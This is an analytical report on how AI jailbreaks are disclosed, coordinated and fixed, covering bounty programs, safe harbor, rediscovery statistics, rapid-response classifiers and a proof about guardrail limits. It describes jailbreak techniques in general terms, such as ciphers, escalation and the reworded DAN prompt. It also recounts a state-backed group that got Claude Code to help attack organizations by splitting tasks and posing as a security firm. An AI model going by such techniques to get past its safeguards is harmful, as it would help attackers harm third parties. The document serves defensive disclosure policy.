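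Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty terms are clearer. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability in its systems, or even that one exists, until it has given written confirmation. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. Under those terms, a researcher could tell Google that a technique works on Gemini, but not that it also works on Claude. But the program excludes jailbreaks, so it is uncertain whether its terms apply to someone who reports one by email.

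### How common the gaps are

The four companies in this example are among the largest in AI, and smaller ones often offer researchers less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's site for a way to report flaws.

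Of the companies studied, 36% had no public reporting channel. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Among companies that make models, only 8% had no channel.

Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Eleven of these mentioned jailbreaks, and three of the 11 accepted reports of them. By contrast, 10 of the 14 policy entries on prompt injection accepted reports of it, as did every policy that mentioned unauthorized access to data through an AI system. The jailbreak figure comes from only 11 companies, and the researchers stopped tracking policies in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic started their newest programs.

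Companies gave Piao and colleagues several reasons for the exclusions in their policies. OpenAI wrote that some problems with a model's output "cannot be fixed directly". Google wrote that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing it might be infeasible. Google's point about sessions holds for a bounty meant to protect its users from one another, since someone who gets Gemini to tell rude jokes harms nobody else's account. It fails for a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. Because a complete fix is difficult, a company has reason not to pay for every variation, but it can still use a report to block the variations it knows about.

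Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws such as data access. Companies were therefore more willing to accept reports of problems that resembled ordinary software vulnerabilities than of those that most often made the news.

### One report for many recipients

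A finder who decides to notify everyone next faces paperwork. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, between June and August 2025.

They identified five problems. Researchers often did not know that reporting channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Definitions of a reportable flaw differed between systems. The information collected also varied widely, from seven fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a MITRE form, and most forms identified the model only by name, although a developer also needs to know the version and how the person accessed it. Recipients seldom passed reports on to other affected companies. Few systems included warnings about material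 that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children, so a researcher could commit a crime by attaching it as evidence.

The team then built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets a finder write one report and send it to many places:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material about children. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.
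2. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30.
3. The tool converts the answers into a standard file that the recipients' software can read. The finder can download this file and send it personally, without leaving a copy on a server.
4. The tool suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. They may include developers, government agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC and incident databases.
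5. The finder chooses among them, and the tool delivers the report through each recipient's own system or official email address.

For a jailbreak that works on four models, the tool replaces four searches and four forms with one. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, so Google could receive a properly formatted report and still consider jailbreaks out of scope. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether the tool gets flaws fixed sooner.

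Sending a jailbreak that still works to many organizations is also risky. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target any central collection of unfixed flaws, which is one reason the tool stores nothing by default, but each recipient will still have its own copy. Some incident databases publish what they receive, so the finder would have to leave them off the list of recipients until the companies had responded.

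### Who coordinates at present

The finder could instead give the jailbreak to an organization that contacts the companies. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988 and has begun to do it for AI. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks, one using a fictional scenario, that worked on several companies' chatbots. Its reporting form is one of only three that Longpre and colleagues found to allow anonymous reports. But many AI researchers had never heard of CERT/CC or the similar services at CISA and MITRE. CERT/CC's customary 45-day deadline is also a poor fit for a weapons jailbreak, since the method may still be dangerous by then.

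AI companies also have a private agreement, negotiated by the Frontier Model Forum, that allows members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks and defenses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. At present, someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI cannot assume that Google will hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both.

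The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, does not fill this gap, because AI jailbreaks are not among its stated tasks. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, its tasks are to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. It uses AI to find flaws in other software. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a bank's payment system, the flaw would fall within Gold Eagle's tasks, but the jailbreak would have to be reported elsewhere.

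K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse passes selected reports to VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC already uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, but the finder could not have used it at launch because it was not open to the public, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*.

Without a common system, organizations that test models have begun to write their own disclosure rules. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy divides flaws into two classes. One class, security vulnerabilities, includes universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in safeguards against hacking or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first, and waits no more than 60 days before publishing unless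 the developer is making a real effort and both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

The other class, behavioral flaws, covers problems such as a chatbot that flatters its users or handles a mental health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to give any warning before publishing these flaws. Publicity can help people choose a safer product and is of little use to criminals, so there may be no reason to wait.

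Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. If Google is right that jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented, it is debatable whether any universal jailbreak meets that condition. Transluce evidently counts blocking a particular technique as a fix, and Anthropic responded to Amazon's report in the same way. The policy lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, so it need not publish a working weapons jailbreak when the 60-day limit expires.

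### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. Someone who found a jailbreak would register with the organization, prove their identity and submit the jailbreak once. Staff would rate its severity on a common scale, with help from outside specialists in subjects such as chemistry. They would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterward, the finder would receive public credit and a bounty from a fund the AI companies pay into.

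The idea builds on a 2025 paper with 34 authors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. One author, writing for Bugcrowd, compared the center's job to managing a software flaw that affects many vendors, where everyone who has to act needs to hear about it before the public does. The paper also called for standard flaw reports, which FLARE-AI now produces, and for legal protection of researchers.

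A clearinghouse would help most with disputes over severity. Currently, a company that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks also decides whether someone has broken it. An outside rating would have been useful in June, when the public had to rely on Anthropic and a reviewer it had chosen. A clearinghouse would also spare finders from signing an NDA with one company that might stop them from warning other companies.

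The clearinghouse would have less power over a slow company than CERT/CC has over a software vendor. CERT/CC can publish a flaw once the deadline passes, but a company might reasonably doubt that the clearinghouse would ever publish a chemical weapons jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a safer form of pressure, in which the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them. A company could still ignore those figures, but its customers and regulators would see them.

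A clearinghouse that handles weapons information has good reason to require proof of identity, but that condition would be hard for some of the most skilled jailbreakers to meet because they use pseudonyms. Pliny, for example, has built a large following without a public identity. The clearinghouse would also depend on money from the companies it would judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that companies take smaller steps immediately. NDAs should cover dangerous answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and allow them to notify governments and other affected developers. Companies should also publish their rating criteria and accept reports all year.

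### Account bans and the law

People who find a jailbreak have to test it before they can report it, and the test itself violates the companies' usage policies. Asking a chatbot for weapons instructions, for example, is prohibited whether or not the person intends to use the answer. The most immediate risk is being banned. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre said that less prominent researchers feared losing their accounts, which he said had happened at many companies, and that some worried about their chances of being hired there. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research even when no company carries it out.

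It is hard to tell how often companies ban researchers, since Anthropic's published total of bans does not count them separately. The threat of a ban most affects people who have no contact at the company to whom they can explain a suspicious conversation.

Prosecution is much less likely. In 2022 the Justice Department promised not to charge good-faith security researchers, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the promise "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy covers research into security flaws, and someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racially biased answers may not be looking for one. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give weapons information is closer to what the policy describes, because it defeats a safeguard.

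Researchers also asked for a temporary exemption from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. It would have protected people from lawsuits under that section when they got around technical measures on generative AI systems to study bias and other failings. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the petition on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own online services. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

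That reasoning seems right about bans, and typing a prompt may not even break a lock on a copyrighted work. But the refusal left researchers without clear assurance that it doesn't, so a cautious university lawyer might still advise against the project. The next round of exemptions is due to end in 2027, but even if a petition succeeded then, the companies could still ban people.

### Safe harbor

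Because the main obstacle is the companies' own rules, Longpre and his colleagues proposed in 2024 that the companies change them. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue people for good-faith research and a technical one to protect their accounts, either by letting an independent body approve researchers or by giving banned researchers a fair appeal.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbor for reporting software flaws does not clearly protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

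In its 2026 bug bounty terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", has made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The promise does not protect the researcher from having their account closed.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a broader template promise that companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that adopt the statement exempt good-faith AI research from any terms of service that would interfere with it, agree not to sue or report the researcher, and agree to state that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. The exemption from the terms of service comes closest to the account protection Longpre wanted, though companies grant it only "on a limited basis". Companies must opt in to this safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older one for ordinary security research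 is on by default for new programs.

Each company's safe harbor promise covers only its own systems. Our finder would need separate promises from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and could lose their account at any company that hadn't made one. Transluce may refuse to give advance warning to a developer that offers no safe harbor or has retaliated against researchers, which gives companies a reason to offer this protection.

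One objection is that criminals would use the same protection. A person planning an attack and a person testing safeguards may type identical prompts, and the attacker could claim to be testing safeguards when the company noticed. HackerOne's terms partly address this by requiring that the research be designed to avoid harm, that its results serve mainly to make the system or its users safer, and that the researcher report it to the company. The terms do not cover someone who uses a jailbreak and keeps quiet about it, or who withholds a finding until the company pays. The police can still investigate because the company's promise does not bind them, and the promise does not require the company to turn off its classifiers.

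The objection is stronger against protecting accounts than against promising not to sue. A company can decide about a lawsuit months later, with all the facts, but it may have to decide about an account while the user is still collecting dangerous answers. A criminal could also report one jailbreak to look respectable while keeping a better one secret. Registration helps a little. Anthropic already requires participants in its bug bounty to use a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name, so its staff can recognize the traffic. A company could do the same for jailbreak research and limit the most dangerous subjects to people whose identity it had checked. That would protect our finder from an automatic ban, but it would exclude people who won't give their names.

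The company and the researcher may still disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone or withdraw protection afterward, and says both sides should look to common practice if they can't agree. It doesn't say who should settle disputes that remain, so in practice the company that controls the account will usually decide.

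## When publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers

Most reporting channels and safe harbors are based on the assumption that a finder should tell the company before the public. This order is right if attackers would gain more than defenders from immediate publication. Researchers have measured parts of this balance for ordinary software, including how fast vendors patch published flaws and how often two people find the same flaw. There is less evidence on jailbreaks, but it is relevant to the same questions.

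### When secrecy works

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted these sayings in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list. The message introduced his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which tries to explain when each saying is right.

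For Swire, whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers depends on what each side learns from it. Flaws in widely used open-source software are hard to hide, and programmers who hear of one can change the code, so openness tends to help defenders. But an army that published a map of its land mines would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders.

He concluded that there was "no logical or necessary difference" between computer security and physical security, only different conditions. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, replied that this was wrong. People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may not notice a hack. This matters for disclosure because defenders cannot learn from attacks they don't see. A company that hosts a chatbot can at least search its records for a jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with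 their copies.

### Why software's rules may not suit AI

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared misuse. It called its gradual release of the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, noting that embargoes on disclosing software flaws often lasted only about a month.

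In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that such borrowed rules might not work for AI. They propose checking the conditions that make disclosure useful in each field, starting with whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another anyway. But they reject the common excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasoned that way, they argue, nobody would hold anything back, so researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

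Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code and jailbreak prompts extend this zone to people with very little skill.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders most when a fix exists and spreads easily. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing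 flaws was normal in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembled the lock problem because it exploited ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from relying on voices to recognize one another. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

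Jailbreaks differ from research and models in at least one way that favors defenders. A company can change a hosted model in one place, as it can a website, and protect every user's potential victims at once. The change may not work for long.

### Patches and attacks after disclosure

The Solaris flaw of 1995 is a single case with a disputed history, so it can't show whether publicity makes vendors patch faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied many flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

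Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors. Vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC handled them, perhaps because they communicated better with CERT/CC or valued its analysis. This suggests that a competent coordinator, as well as the threat of embarrassment, can speed up patching.

The result depends on the method. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same research group's data stayed unpatched, and said the curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Such a plot can mislead if the publicly disclosed flaws differed in other ways from those reported privately, for example in severity or in whether CERT/CC was involved. It is still a reason not to treat 29 days as a fixed figure. Another is that the flaws date from the early 2000s, before most vendors had bounties or disclosure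 policies.

A faster patch helps defenders less if publication also brings more attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before and after flaws were made public. They worked at Symantec, a security company with records of files downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They looked up when malicious files known to exploit particular flaws first appeared in those records. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, someone had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

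They found 18 such flaws. eWEEK reported that the secret attacks had begun between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the Bugtraq dispute can use these numbers. Secrecy had left some victims exposed for most of a year without a warning, as Levy and others had argued. But those early attacks reached few computers, and the great majority of attacks came after the announcement, as Culp would have expected. The study covered only flaws that had since been disclosed, so it may have missed the longest secret attacks.

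### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how likely it is that someone else will find a secret flaw, and got very different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used private data on more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. A group of professional exploit developers had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and made public 5.76% of the underlying flaws. In a typical 90-day period, the figure was only 0.87%.

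Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' bug records instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, and included only serious flaws:

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
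| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the study's first version, which put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had filed of its own reports. Other errors probably make the rates too low. Nobody has much reason to report a flaw after the patch is out, so later rediscoveries go uncounted. Records were also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

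The studies' results differ mainly because they examined different flaws and different pairs of finders. RAND's developers wanted flaws they could turn into reliable attacks, and they may have used different techniques from people who report bugs to vendors. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that at least one person had already reported, often in software that many people were testing with similar tools. RAND's sample was also small, with complete dates for only 127 exploits. The data remains private, so outsiders can't check it.

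Neither study directly measured how likely an attacker is to find a flaw that a researcher has just reported. The vendors' records include only second finders who also reported the flaw. Still, the two studies' estimates differ enough to affect policy. The RAND figure implies less than a 1% chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo like Project Zero's. In the vendors' records, other people reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months of the first report.

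Small yearly rates add up if a flaw stays secret for long. Suppose the chance that someone else finds it is *r* each year. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance that someone has found it by then is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

At RAND's rate of 5.76%, the chance is about 26% after five years. At the Chrome rate it is about 44%, and at the Android rate about 71%.

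The formula assumes that the chance of rediscovery is the same every year and for every flaw, which is not quite true. At RAND's rate, it predicts a 56% overlap after 14 years, but Ablon and Bogart found 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period. The difference is partly because the developers found many of the flaws late in the period, leaving less time for others to find them. In the vendors' records, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Several people may find an easy flaw at about the same time, while a difficult one lasts for years.

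Both studies also predate the AI tools that led different researchers to report the same bugs to the Linux kernel team on the same day in 2026. If this is typical of heavily studied code, the 2017 rates are now too low for such code.

### Are flaws few or plentiful?

Finding and fixing a flaw helps most if attackers have few others to use. Suppose attackers know ten flaws in a program, and researchers find and fix ten at random. If the program has only 20 flaws, the attackers lose five of theirs on average. If it has 1,000, they lose on average only a tenth of one.

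Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term benefit. Andy Ozment replied with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws. If researchers kept finding the same flaws, there were perhaps not so many to find.

As Ablon and Bogart point out, though, a low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. Either explanation can reassure governments that keep flaws secret for spying. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects the public only a little, and if they are hard to find, an enemy probably won't find the same one. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation of the two 2017 studies, the case for disclosure is that even a small chance of rediscovery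 may be too risky when the possible harm is great.

Rediscovery rates also vary with a flaw's severity. The bounty platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its users had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level below. A program can therefore have a few shallow flaws that everyone finds and many more deep ones that hardly anyone finds.

Vendors can remove a whole class of flaws at once, as prepared statements did for SQL injection in programs that used them. Whether publishing a jailbreak helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on whether the company can make that kind of repair or has to block prompts one at a time.

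### How hard jailbreaks are to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The effort required varies widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between versions released six months apart. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes.

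Davies attributed the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to jailbreak, since it accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a jailbreak takes longer to find. If an expert needs ten minutes, a determined amateur can probably find one too, and publishing it gives attackers little. If an expert needs seven hours, publication may give a working method to thousands of people who would never have found it. Better safeguards therefore make careless publication more harmful, though they also make successful attacks rarer. By 2026 the strongest models were even harder to jailbreak, at an estimated cost of $14,000 or more in FAR.AI's tests.

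Counting jailbreaks is harder than counting software flaws because people can reword one prompt in many ways. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's paper on its tests, explains why this makes the average cost per jailbreak misleading. Suppose testers spend $1,000 on a model and find 100 universal jailbreaks, an average of $10 each. If all 100 are versions of one trick, finding that trick in the first place may cost an attacker far more than $10. FAR.AI therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak.

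The value of a fix depends on the same distinction. One good classifier update might block 100 versions of a single trick, but 100 separate tricks could need 100 updates. FAR.AI found tens or hundreds of jailbreaks in two of the four models it tested. Those counts show that the models are easy to break, but a company can't tell from them how many underlying weaknesses it has to repair.

Even the raw counts are uncertain. People checked a sample of the automatic grader's decisions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it had missed 21 of 85 real successes, so the testers may have underestimated how many jailbreaks worked on that model.

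### Whether a fix covers the next version

Companies can fix hosted models quickly, as OpenAI's blocks on DAN and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 showed. But users soon reworded DAN, so a quick fix helps only if it also covers close variants.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a company could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. They used six families, including prompts written in cipher and conversations that escalate gradually. Their best method worked like this:

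1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. A language model summarizes how the example works and writes about 1,000 imitations that request other harmful things.
3. The defender trains a safety classifier on the imitations together with ordinary, harmless messages.
4. The researchers test the new classifier on fresh attacks of the same kind, and then on variants it has not seen, such as a different cipher.

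Across three models, attacks of the same kind succeeded on average 99.6% less often than before, and the unseen variants 93.6% less often. The classifier refused harmless messages only slightly more often. Another method, which searched for telltale patterns of characters, worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against the variants.

The three models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep making changes until something worked. The method also requires the company to notice a successful jailbreak, which is hard if the user keeps it secret.

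A company that runs a guardrail on real traffic has since reported similar results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of retraining, each prompted by a new kind of harmful request. On one kind, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the guardrail's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods it had never been trained on. Each round included the material from earlier rounds, so the guardrail remained effective against older threats.

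Some systems try to detect when they need an update. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents one that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. It typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, although complex attacks took as many as 38. When the developers of the production guardrail tried AdaptiveGuard on their own traffic, it failed to learn several new threats because the requests looked ordinary and never triggered an update. Amazon's researchers had also worded their request as ordinary programming work.

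These studies weaken one argument for immediate publication. If a single example is enough to train a useful defense, the company can get it from a private report without attackers seeing it. Publication is still useful when the company ignores the report, as SpaceXAI appeared to do with Barton-Cooper's. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that publicity might then lead to a fix, although nobody has measured its effect on AI companies.

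A private report to one company also leaves its competitors uninformed. Apostol Vassilev said in NIST's June 2026 announcement of his proof about guardrails that once attackers find such a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another soon afterward. A public post would alert every attacker as well as all the affected companies, so it is better to tell the companies together in private.

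### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof is based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev first shows that a policy has to block infinitely many prompts if prompts can be any length. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to the front and make a longer forbidden one. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

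Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and output that prompt. The program's length grows with *n* only because it contains the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write. For a large enough *n*, the program would be shorter than *n* bits and would output a prompt that no such short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit prompt length.

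The truth that the checker misses in this argument is about the length of programs. Vassilev takes a further step when he infers that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. A guardrail that refused everything would let nothing harmful through, so the practical difficulty must come from having to answer legitimate users as well. His discussion of ambiguity explains this better than the theorem does. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not show which.

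The proof also does not establish how many jailbreaks a model has or how long it takes to find one. Vassilev stresses that it gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks, and that each new rule can still block prompts that worked before. He recommends constant red teaming, frequent updates and preparations to limit the damage from successful attacks, until the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". An attacker with $300 may give up on a model that costs $14,000 to jailbreak, but a government probably would not.

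A company therefore cannot promise a finder that it will eventually fix every flaw in the model and make publication safe, but it can reasonably ask for time to block a particular technique and its obvious variants.

### Models that nobody can recall

In the tests Davies described, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than hosted ones. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only people who choose to install it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this looks like the master-key problem, because publishing a flaw informs attackers immediately, while defenders may have no practical way to change the copies already in use.

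But publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may also help attackers less, because many of them can retrain the model or download an altered copy instead.

A business that offers an open-weight model through its own website can still use the information to add a classifier, just as OpenAI can for ChatGPT. Warning such businesses privately would be better than warning them publicly, but the developer may not know who they are. The finder may then have to choose between leaving them uninformed and telling everyone. Publishing a general description without the working prompt is a sensible compromise.

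### Crimes that used jailbreaks

All of this concerns what attackers could do with a published jailbreak, and it is harder to establish what they have done. The fake bikini picture on Reddit's largest jailbreak forum is one known case of a public community helping someone harm a stranger.

More serious attackers have devised their own methods. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The group divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company. Jailbreakers had discussed both tricks publicly for years, but the group did not need to copy anyone's finished prompt, so withholding a particular prompt would probably not have stopped it. The person who wanted the bikini picture, by contrast,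 depended on others for help.

Two cases cannot show what proportion of crimes depend on public jailbreaks. AI companies are in the best position to find out, because they could compare messages from accounts they ban for serious misuse with public jailbreak collections such as Pliny's.
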